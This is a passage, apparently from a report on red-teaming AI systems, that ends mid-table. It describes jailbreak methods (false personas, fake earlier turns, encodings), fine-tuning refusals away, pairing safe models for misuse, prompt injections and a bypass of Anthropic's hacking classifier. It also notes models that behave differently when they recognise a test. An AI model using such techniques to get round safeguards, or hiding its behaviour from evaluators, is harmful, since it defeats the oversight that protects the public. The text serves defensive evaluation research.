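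In a week, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try known jailbreaks. They rarely have time to build a scaffold for the new model or repeat a test that broke, so they can easily miss what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. Evaluators would get queries and basic information for a minor update, and white-box access with full documentation for a model that is far more capable than earlier ones. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to share their internal results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

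METR got considerably more access in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, one of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of assessments for August to October. Because raw reasoning still counts as black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale, much of the advance was in what the companies told METR about the setting in which they used the models.

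Reading a model's outputs may not be enough if the model behaves differently when it notices a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need white-box access because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Evaluators with such access can alter the model's activations during a test, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo runs evaluations itself, so it has an interest in getting more access, but the problem it describes would undermine any test that relies on reading outputs.

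Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or model weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tools remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or inviting auditors on site, as nuclear facilities do with international inspectors. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make remote access flexible, thorough and secure all at the same time.

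### Two realistic attackers

An auditor may want more access than any attacker has, because her job is to find flaws. But a red team that wants to estimate the chance of a real attack should limit itself to what the attacker can do. For Wang and colleagues, what the attacker can do differs greatly between a hosted service and a model with open weights.

On a hosted service, where the provider can ban users and fix weaknesses, a realistic attacker must succeed within a limited number of requests or disguise his goal. If the provider bans an account after 50 suspicious requests, he might open 20 accounts to get 1,000 requests. The red team should therefore also test whether the provider can link the accounts.

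An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer faces no such limits, and he can also skip the jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues argue that anyone who can run a model and compute its gradients can usually fine-tune its safeguards away. A study that attacks an open-weight model only with prompts therefore simulates an attacker who uses a harder method than he needs to. Such a study can still be useful to a developer that plans to keep its model behind an API and wants a wide margin of safety.

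Fine-tuning access falls between open and closed weights. Several providers have let customers fine-tune hosted models, which lets an attacker do some of what open weights would allow, though the provider can still inspect the attacker's training data. A closed model can also become open if someone steals its weights.

### Retraining an open model to do its worst

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and notes that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm from refusal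 rates, which apply only to the model as released.

The researchers assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely.

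The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it for two kinds of harm. For biology, they gave it a web browser and a mix of specialist questions, including some that asked it to find errors another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a program or decoding a file to find a hidden string.

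The biology results show that testing the released version can greatly understate a model's capabilities. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Even then, it was well below the experts at finding errors in protocols.

To judge whether such scores were dangerous, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that also had a browser.

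Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. The browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because its general skills were poor. For example, it wasted time on slow commands or gave up too early.

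Repeated tries could partly make up for this. The researchers estimated that, with 367 tries at each professional challenge, the model would solve 75% of them. An attacker with unlimited use of the model could make that many tries when searching downloaded code for flaws, but would probably set off alarms when attacking a live company network.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. The experiment may still have underestimated the worst case, since the training sets were fairly small and the scaffolds simple. Wallace and colleagues also did not retrain the rival open models, so the comparison overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

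They raise another problem with judging a release by how much it adds to existing open models. If each new model is 3 points better than the last, ten releases add 30 points, though each looks like a small step. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Removing knowledge before release

Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its weights were due to be released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, previously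 the best open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11 on average, while the best US models averaged between 28 and 29 steps. The network had no active defenders, and triggering an alarm carried no penalty.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. This allows a fair comparison of ability, but not of how much the models would help a criminal, because the public versions of the closed models have those safeguards on. A criminal might find K3 more useful than a stronger model that blocks their requests.

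Since an attacker with the weights can get around filters and refusals, a developer that wants to limit an open-weight model's hacking ability has to limit what the model learns. Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company found hacking ability had risen steadily as it trained the model more. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

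Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test. The AI receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to exploit the flaw to run any code it chooses. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. A version of K3.1 Pro trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 solved 33.3%.

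The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). Much of a model's ability to exploit software probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Similarly, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, which had trained on the full amount.

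Moonshot's comparison isolates a safeguard in the model unusually well, because the two versions differ mainly in the security material. It does not measure how much ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the released model on public security data, though the 90.5% version gives a rough idea. A more direct test would repeat OpenAI's experiment by retraining the released weights for hacking and rerunning the same tasks.

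An 81% score on Moonshot's test also does not mean that the model could break into 81% of real targets. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run its own code. The best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Moonshot's tasks may be easier.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. According to Maier, Moonshot holds that open weights should not push the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also reports that an open rival, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored higher, at 85.7%. These comparisons suggest that K3.1 Pro adds little to what the most capable models can already do. They are less reassuring about what attackers can do freely, since attackers would have to get around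 the closed models' filters and bans.

### Combining models that are safe separately

An attacker can combine a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that complies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observe that many harmful tasks consist of a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. The attacker can give the hard part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one.

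In their main experiment, the researchers tried to produce working programs with deliberate security flaws, of the kind an attacker might slip into a public code library. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. The strong model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a sound program without being told about any flaw, and the weak model, Llama 2 70B, then edited the flaw in. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded about 3% of the time at best because it could seldom write the program.

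Splitting the task was not enough when one model did both parts. Llama's success rate stayed at about 3% and Opus's at zero. The gain from combining models also depended on which weak model was used. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, while the larger Mixtral's rose only from 25% to 31%.

For tasks with no obvious dividing line, Jones and colleagues had the weak model invent related but harmless problems, which the strong model solved. The weak model then used the solutions as worked examples for the harmful task. On a set of hacking scripts, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 11% to 22%.

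GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and Claude wrote the problems, so the exact rates are uncertain. But errors by the judge are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, and the pattern also appeared in an experiment with image generators, where the results were labelled by hand. The researchers did not try hard to jailbreak the strong models, and a good jailbreak might have done better than combining models. The models are also old now, and an attacker today could use an open-weight model far stronger than any in the study as the weak partner. More of the harmful steps would then be easy enough for the weak model, but the attacker might also need less help from a strong one.

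Neither developer could have found this danger by testing its own model, since Opus refused the harmful request and Llama usually failed at it. Testing the whole service would not have helped Anthropic either, because its filters and monitoring staff would have received only ordinary programming questions, while the harmful editing took place on someone else's computer. A test with the refusals switched off might have revealed what Opus could do, but developers usually respond to such a finding with refusals, filters and bans, none of which is triggered when every request is harmless.

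A strong model could avoid contributing only by refusing the harmless part too, which would mean refusing ordinary programmers' requests. Jones and colleagues instead want red teams to test a new model together with others that attackers can get, and to keep testing while the model is in use. Developers can do this because they can download open-weight models, but the results go out of date quickly. If attackers can already choose from 50 models, one more release creates 50 new pairs, and a model that was safe in combination with the first 50 may not be safe with the new one.

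## Tests of safeguarded services built on the same model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two services. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking or dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights without the hacking filters, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Because the weights are identical, any consistent difference between their test results must come from what Anthropic built around the model. On 12 June, after researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's filters, a US government order led Anthropic to shut down both services. Much of the debate that followed was about which part of the system, if any, had failed.

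### How one model became two services

A classifier, in this setting, is a separate AI system that checks conversations for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds one for help with building frontier AI models, and explains how the hacking safeguard works:

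1. A probe, which is a small program that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic.
2. If the probe flags a conversation, a language model trained to recognise harmful hacking requests examines it.
3. That model's verdict, combined with the probe's, determines whether the service blocks the request.
4. After a block in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Software that calls Fable through the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has asked for the same fallback.

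At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. A red team that sends requests to Fable may get an answer from Fable, an answer from Opus or no answer, and has to record which. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable for this reason. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

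At first, the service gave worse answers to requests about building frontier models and did not tell the user. Anthropic responded to a backlash by switching to a visible fallback the day after release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A tester who used the service before the change would have underestimated the model without knowing why.

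In an Anthropic test with the safeguards off, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable's safeguards have to keep the public from using that extra ability. On another test of exploit writing, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus does. The benchmark supports this for people who don't try to disguise what they are doing, but it doesn't show how much useful work the stronger model had finished in those 27 turns.

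On a broader set of harmful requests, the filters made no measurable difference. Anthropic sent both services requests from 16 areas of its usage policy, in seven languages. Fable responded harmlessly to 96.94% and Mythos to 97.09%, a gap within the margin of error. The new filters do not cover many of these areas, such as child safety and election integrity, so both scores mostly reflect the refusals that Anthropic trained into the shared weights. Adding the consumer app's system prompt raised Fable's rate to 98.51%.

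To test Fable's hacking safeguards, Anthropic wrote tasks that its older Opus models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could rewind the conversation after a block. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards.

Using manual and automated methods, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak within a few hours that got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably complete a long one.

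Anthropic's launch post also cites a bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, while a narrow one unlocks a particular task. According to the system card, most of this effort went into a public contest that targeted a different model, Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to Fable's. That contest produced two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts. The private contest on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind after a block.

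Opus is a reasonable stand-in for testing the language-model classifier, which was the same in both contests. It works less well for testing the probe, because a probe reads the activations of the model it guards, and Anthropic had to train a separate one for Opus. A jailbreak that fails against Opus and its probe might still work against Fable.

Mythos 5 has no hacking filter, and its main protection is the vetting of partners. A red team testing the service would try to pass that vetting under a false identity or take over a partner's account.

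### The Amazon report and the export order

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable so that it identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that calls to Washington directly preceded a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Amodei. The order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both services, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A source familiar with Anthropic told *Fortune* that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier word of a national security threat. (Had Anthropic released the weights openly, it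 could not have withdrawn them at all.)

On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review of the national security concerns. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

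Anthropic says Fable had only done routine defensive work. The company gave the same task to weaker models, and several, including Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, also found the vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong.

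It is hard to call the episode a failure of the model, because Anthropic gives the same model to defenders so that they can find vulnerabilities. Whether such a request is defensive depends on who is asking and whose code it is, so the missing-context argument applies here too. Anthropic relied on the classifier because it did not expect the model alone to distinguish defensive requests from others.

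The filter's performance is more open to dispute. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique reached only this margin. But the list of uses Anthropic published after the redeployment puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable is supposed to block. Only finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find counts as low-risk. By that standard, the filter should have blocked the exploit code, even if the code was of little use to an attacker.

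There is also a reasonable case for the government's caution. Outsiders had got past the filter within three days, and Anthropic had described the model behind it as having the strongest hacking abilities in the world. The comparison with weaker models shows that these outputs added little, but it does not show the most that the technique could obtain. If the targets were easy, Fable's answers would resemble Haiku's no matter how much of Fable's skill the bypass had unlocked.

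A better test would apply the technique to targets that Mythos 5 can break and Opus 4.8 usually cannot, such as those in the Firefox test. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but its account does not describe such a test. On 12 June officials may well not have known whether the technique exposed such a capability. That uncertainty would justify concern, but it is much less clear that it justified shutting out every foreign national at such short notice.

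The figure of over 99% also needs care because it applies to only one technique. An attacker who has read about the fix will try something else, so a retest by people free to adapt would be more informative. In the apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus or its own safeguards refuse, the user gets much the same output. Anthropic believes the output was harmless, which would mean the new classifier prevents little harm while flagging innocent coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. If the output was dangerous, the fallback is a problem because users can still get it from Opus.

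Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort a real attack would still take, and how easily others could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first factor counts as informational only.

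One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been serious. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is therefore open to an objection that OpenAI's researchers raised when they compared gpt-oss with rival models: as the tools on the market improve, increasingly dangerous output counts as nothing new.

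### The price of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break services like Fable. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared Fable with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers tested Fable in the week of 13 July, after the service had returned with the new classifier.

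The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Examples include a false persona, invented earlier turns in which the model complied, and encodings that disguise a request. A program combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced red teamer assembled 500 more. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. For each service and domain, a candidate went through up to three rounds:

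1. The researchers tried it on 8 requests and kept it if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests, with the same pass mark.
3. They ran the remaining candidates on all 72 requests in the domain. A candidate that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Service | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-built candidates | Cost of finding one by random search |
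|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |

The costs for Gemini and Grok are averages, calculated by dividing the total spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found none for Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues calculated a lower bound instead. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such candidates would work, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An attacker would then expect to try more than 300 candidates to find one that works. The bound is the same for both services, so it does not show which is harder to break.

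A cost suits a layered service better than a success rate does. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 gets past every layer and then works on almost any request in its domain. The success rate across candidates is 0.1%, which sounds safe, but the attacker can use the successful one again and again. The public's protection lies in how much he must spend to find it, which is roughly

cost ≈ price per request × requests needed to test a candidate × candidates tried per success.

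An extra layer that stops some of the remaining jailbreaks raises the last factor. The middle factor matters because a jailbreak that works once may be a fluke, so an attacker who wants a dependable one has to test it repeatedly. Evaluators can also use a cost to compare services that rely on different defences, and can weigh it against what an attacker stands to gain. A cost of $14,000 will not deter a gang that expects $1 million from a ransomware attack, but it might deter someone acting alone.

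### How firm the dollar figures are

The amounts depend heavily on the method. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak, allowing for near-duplicate candidates. Excluding biology, where random search found nothing, this attacker would pay $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. So the claim that Gemini broke for under $300 holds only for the average. An attacker who skipped the quick first screening would pay up to $954 for Grok and about $6,200 for Gemini.

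FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, about an eighth of the paper's $206 estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. The services rank in the same order across the methods and settings the researchers tried, so the ranking is more dependable than any single price.

The summary also states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain. The paper does not support this for biology. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four services, and none of the expert's candidates was universal for Grok 4.5 either. The most likely reason is that all four companies filter biology heavily. The table below shows the share of harmful requests without a jailbreak that each service blocked before the model began to answer. The figures average two sets of requests, one more technical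 than the other.

| Service | Biological | Cyber | Chemical | Explosives | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 88% | 1% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 6% |

Outside biology, jailbreaks against Gemini and Grok mostly had to overcome the models' own refusals. In ten tries at each of 360 plain requests, Gemini complied with only one request and Grok with 15, but hundreds of combined jailbreaks got through. A red team that tested only plain requests would have rated both services highly.

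GPT-5.6 Sol blocked few chemical or explosives requests in advance but still withstood the tests, so something else protected it, perhaps better-trained refusals or a check on the model's output. An outside tester cannot tell which. Fable's filters stopped every plain request, so a tester can learn almost nothing from these results about how the model behind the filters would have responded.

Scoring errors may also have hidden some biological jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels on 600 responses and found that the judges missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar, and would need to work on about 98% to reach it. In biology the judges missed a third of real successes, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request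 would score only 67% on average.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because ten expert-built jailbreaks did pass the biological test on the older Grok 4.3. The estimate of a third also rests on only 60 examples. Still, finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in cyber, where the judges missed 11%.

### What the price leaves out

The researchers used fixed prompts rather than attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they acknowledge can be more effective against strong defences. The UK institute's experience suggests that this matters, since its testers needed only a few hours to get Fable to answer single hacking questions. Eight hours of expert work at $500 an hour would cost $4,000, well below the $14,000 bound. The two results are compatible, because the institute tested the launch version of the filters and its jailbreak may not have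 met FAR.AI's standard for a universal one. But the bound applies only to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's toolkit, and it excludes the cost of building that toolkit.

Other omissions make real attacks look cheaper than they are. The estimate counts the price of the requests but not the accounts an attacker would lose to bans. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that stretch over many requests, and these records could expose a search through hundreds of candidates. The measure also depends on the provider's prices, so halving the charge per request would halve the estimated cost of breaking the service, even with the same safeguards.

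The price also does not show what the attacker gets. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct or would help anyone do harm. They sent all requests as chat messages, so the results do not cover a model that uses tools to carry out an attack. A $58 jailbreak may give the attacker less than a $14,000 one. But if the service that is cheaper to jailbreak is good enough for his purpose, he will use it, and stronger safeguards on other services will not stop him.

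### Filters that miss the same requests

Timm and colleagues advise companies to screen what goes into a model, its reasoning and what comes out, and they compare such layers to the engines of an aircraft that can land after losing one. The comparison breaks down in a common mode failure, when the layers miss the same requests. The chance that a harmful request gets past filters A and B is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

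Testing B alone does not give the last term. In an invented example, a company sends 1,000 harmful requests through filter A, which misses 50, and is choosing a second filter from three candidates.

| Second filter | Misses when tested alone, out of 1,000 | Misses among the 50 that A let through | Harmful requests that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, errors unrelated to A's | 50 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
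| Equally good, errors much like A's | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Much worse alone, but built differently | 200 | 5 | 5 |

Of the 50 requests that A let through, the filter with errors like A's stops only 5, while the one that looks four times worse on its own stops 45. A company that tested each filter only alone would reject the better choice. Recording each filter's decision on every request shows what it adds to the pair. Adding the filter with different errors may also block more harmless requests. If A blocks 2% of them and the new filter blocks 3%, the pair could block up to 5%.

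Attackers make the overlap worse. If both filters read plain text, a request in an unfamiliar code may get past both, and an attacker who discovers this will send every request in that code. Two filters can therefore look nearly independent on ordinary harmful requests and fail together under attack. A fairer test is to run filter B on the attacks that have already beaten filter A. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's activations partly because this is often harder to fool than a filter that reads only text.

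The order of the layers also affects how many harmful requests get through. In Fable's hacking safeguard, the language model checks only conversations that the probe has flagged. Suppose the probe misses 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the language model wrongly clears 5% of the other 950, or about 48. If the language model's decision were final, about 98 harmful requests would get through, almost twice as many as with the probe alone. But the language model can also clear harmless requests that the probe flagged by mistake, and the company does not have to run it on all traffic.

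Anthropic combines the two verdicts, so the real losses may be smaller. But an attack that the probe misses never reaches the second check. A red team with the developer's cooperation should therefore attack the probe separately, then test whether the model's own refusals or Anthropic's later review of traffic would stop the attacks that get past it.

These results also go out of date whenever a company adjusts a filter. After Fable's launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it to let more harmless questions through. Anyone relying on a test of Fable's biology safeguards needs to know which version of the classifier the testers faced, even if the model has not changed.

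## Red teaming of finished products and live deployments

The testers of Fable and its rivals sent their attacks to the AI itself. Attackers can also target a finished product's other software, such as the program that opens an uploaded video, and Microsoft's AI red team tests that too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024.

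### Microsoft's hundred products

The team has tested bare models, which customers usually reach through a cloud service, and systems such as copilots and plugins. It starts an operation with a harm that could occur and works back to the ways someone might cause it. What it tests for depends on what the AI can do and where people use it. Testers needn't try instructions written in base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters, on a small model that cannot decode them. They should worry more about a model when it summarises patient records than when it helps a novelist.

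One target was an application that used generative AI to process videos. The attack needed no prompts:

1. The testers scanned the services behind the application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video.
2. They wrote a malicious m3u8 file, a kind of playlist that tells software where to fetch the parts of a video.
3. They sent the file to the service and watched its replies for details of internal resources.

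Security engineers call this flaw server-side request forgery. An attacker who cannot reach a company's internal network gets one of its servers to send requests there. The developers installed a newer FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The flaw was not in the model, so no test of the model would have found it, even with full access to the weights.

In another operation, the testers used weaknesses of the model as steps in a longer attack. They first wrote prompts in a language that is rare in training data to learn which internal Python functions the system had. They then used an indirect prompt injection to get the system to write a script that called those functions. Running the script gave them private user data. A test in a chat window might have shown that the model follows instructions it should ignore, but not that following them could expose users'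 data.

Other weaknesses were in the model alone. One model that accepts images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. Anyone with access to just the model could have found this if they had thought to try images.

The team also poses as ordinary users. It asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying gender, then generated 50 images per prompt and labelled the people's genders by hand. In other operations, testers wrote to a chatbot as someone who had lost a loved one or who intended to harm himself. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. Testing as ordinary users partly answers the objection that red teams, with their military origins, look only for harm caused by adversaries.

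Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attacks on whole systems often work best in practice, and that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, or better. They base both conclusions on experience, without a comparison group. To test the first, Microsoft could have given two teams the same product and the same number of days, and limited one team to attacking the model. The paper also doesn't report how many of the weaknesses were in models and how many were elsewhere. Its five case studies, which Microsoft chose, show that serious flaws can exist outside the model, but not how common such flaws are. The second conclusion is also less certain because testers with a deadline tend to try simple attacks first and may stop when one works.

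### What developers report testing

Other organisations may mean something quite different by red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and found that exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in their targets, resources, methods and the decisions that followed. Feffer and colleagues thought red teaming was useful as a broad idea, but warned that offering it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective without making anyone much safer.

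Agents have since become ordinary products, but their developers still publish little about testing them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work. The researchers found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries about safety (eight for each agent).

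A company with a blank entry may have red teamed its product thoroughly and not published the results, as most companies do not publish their security tests. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did no experiments of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Even so, a customer choosing between these agents could not have told which ones had been tested.

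Nearly all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose makers publish safety tests, but those tests don't cover the tools and permissions that another company adds. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds the same gap in system cards, the documents in which developers describe an AI system and its risks. Most cards concentrate on the model and leave out the controls around it, such as login checks, isolation, logging and patch levels. An unpatched program can be the weak point, as it was in Microsoft's video application.

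### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

Outsiders can test agents without waiting for the developers. In 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK's AI Security Institute held a public contest that offered prize money for making agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Contestants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them produced a violation, such as unauthorised access to data or an illicit payment. In one example, a user talked a medical assistant into calling a tool that opened another patient's records, and the assistant then disclosed them. (The organisers call all such attacks prompt injections, although by NIST's definitions this one is a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user.)

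About one attack in 30 succeeded, which is a high rate if an attacker can keep trying. The organisers also ran a selection of the strongest attacks against 19 models, and nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. As in Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest, the contestants faced no penalty for failing, so the rate is weak evidence of how often attackers succeed when a company can ban them.

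Many successful attacks can exploit the same weakness, so 60,000 successful attacks do not mean 60,000 weaknesses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an automated red team collects thousands of successful prompt injections and a developer uses them to train an agent to resist such attacks. It compared two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

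He and colleagues then trained copies of the model on each collection and attacked them in three new ways on 40 other tasks. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B and used two training methods. One rewarded the agent for doing the user's task and ignoring the injection, and the other had it copy recordings of correct behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful new attack hijacked.

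| Model and training method | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
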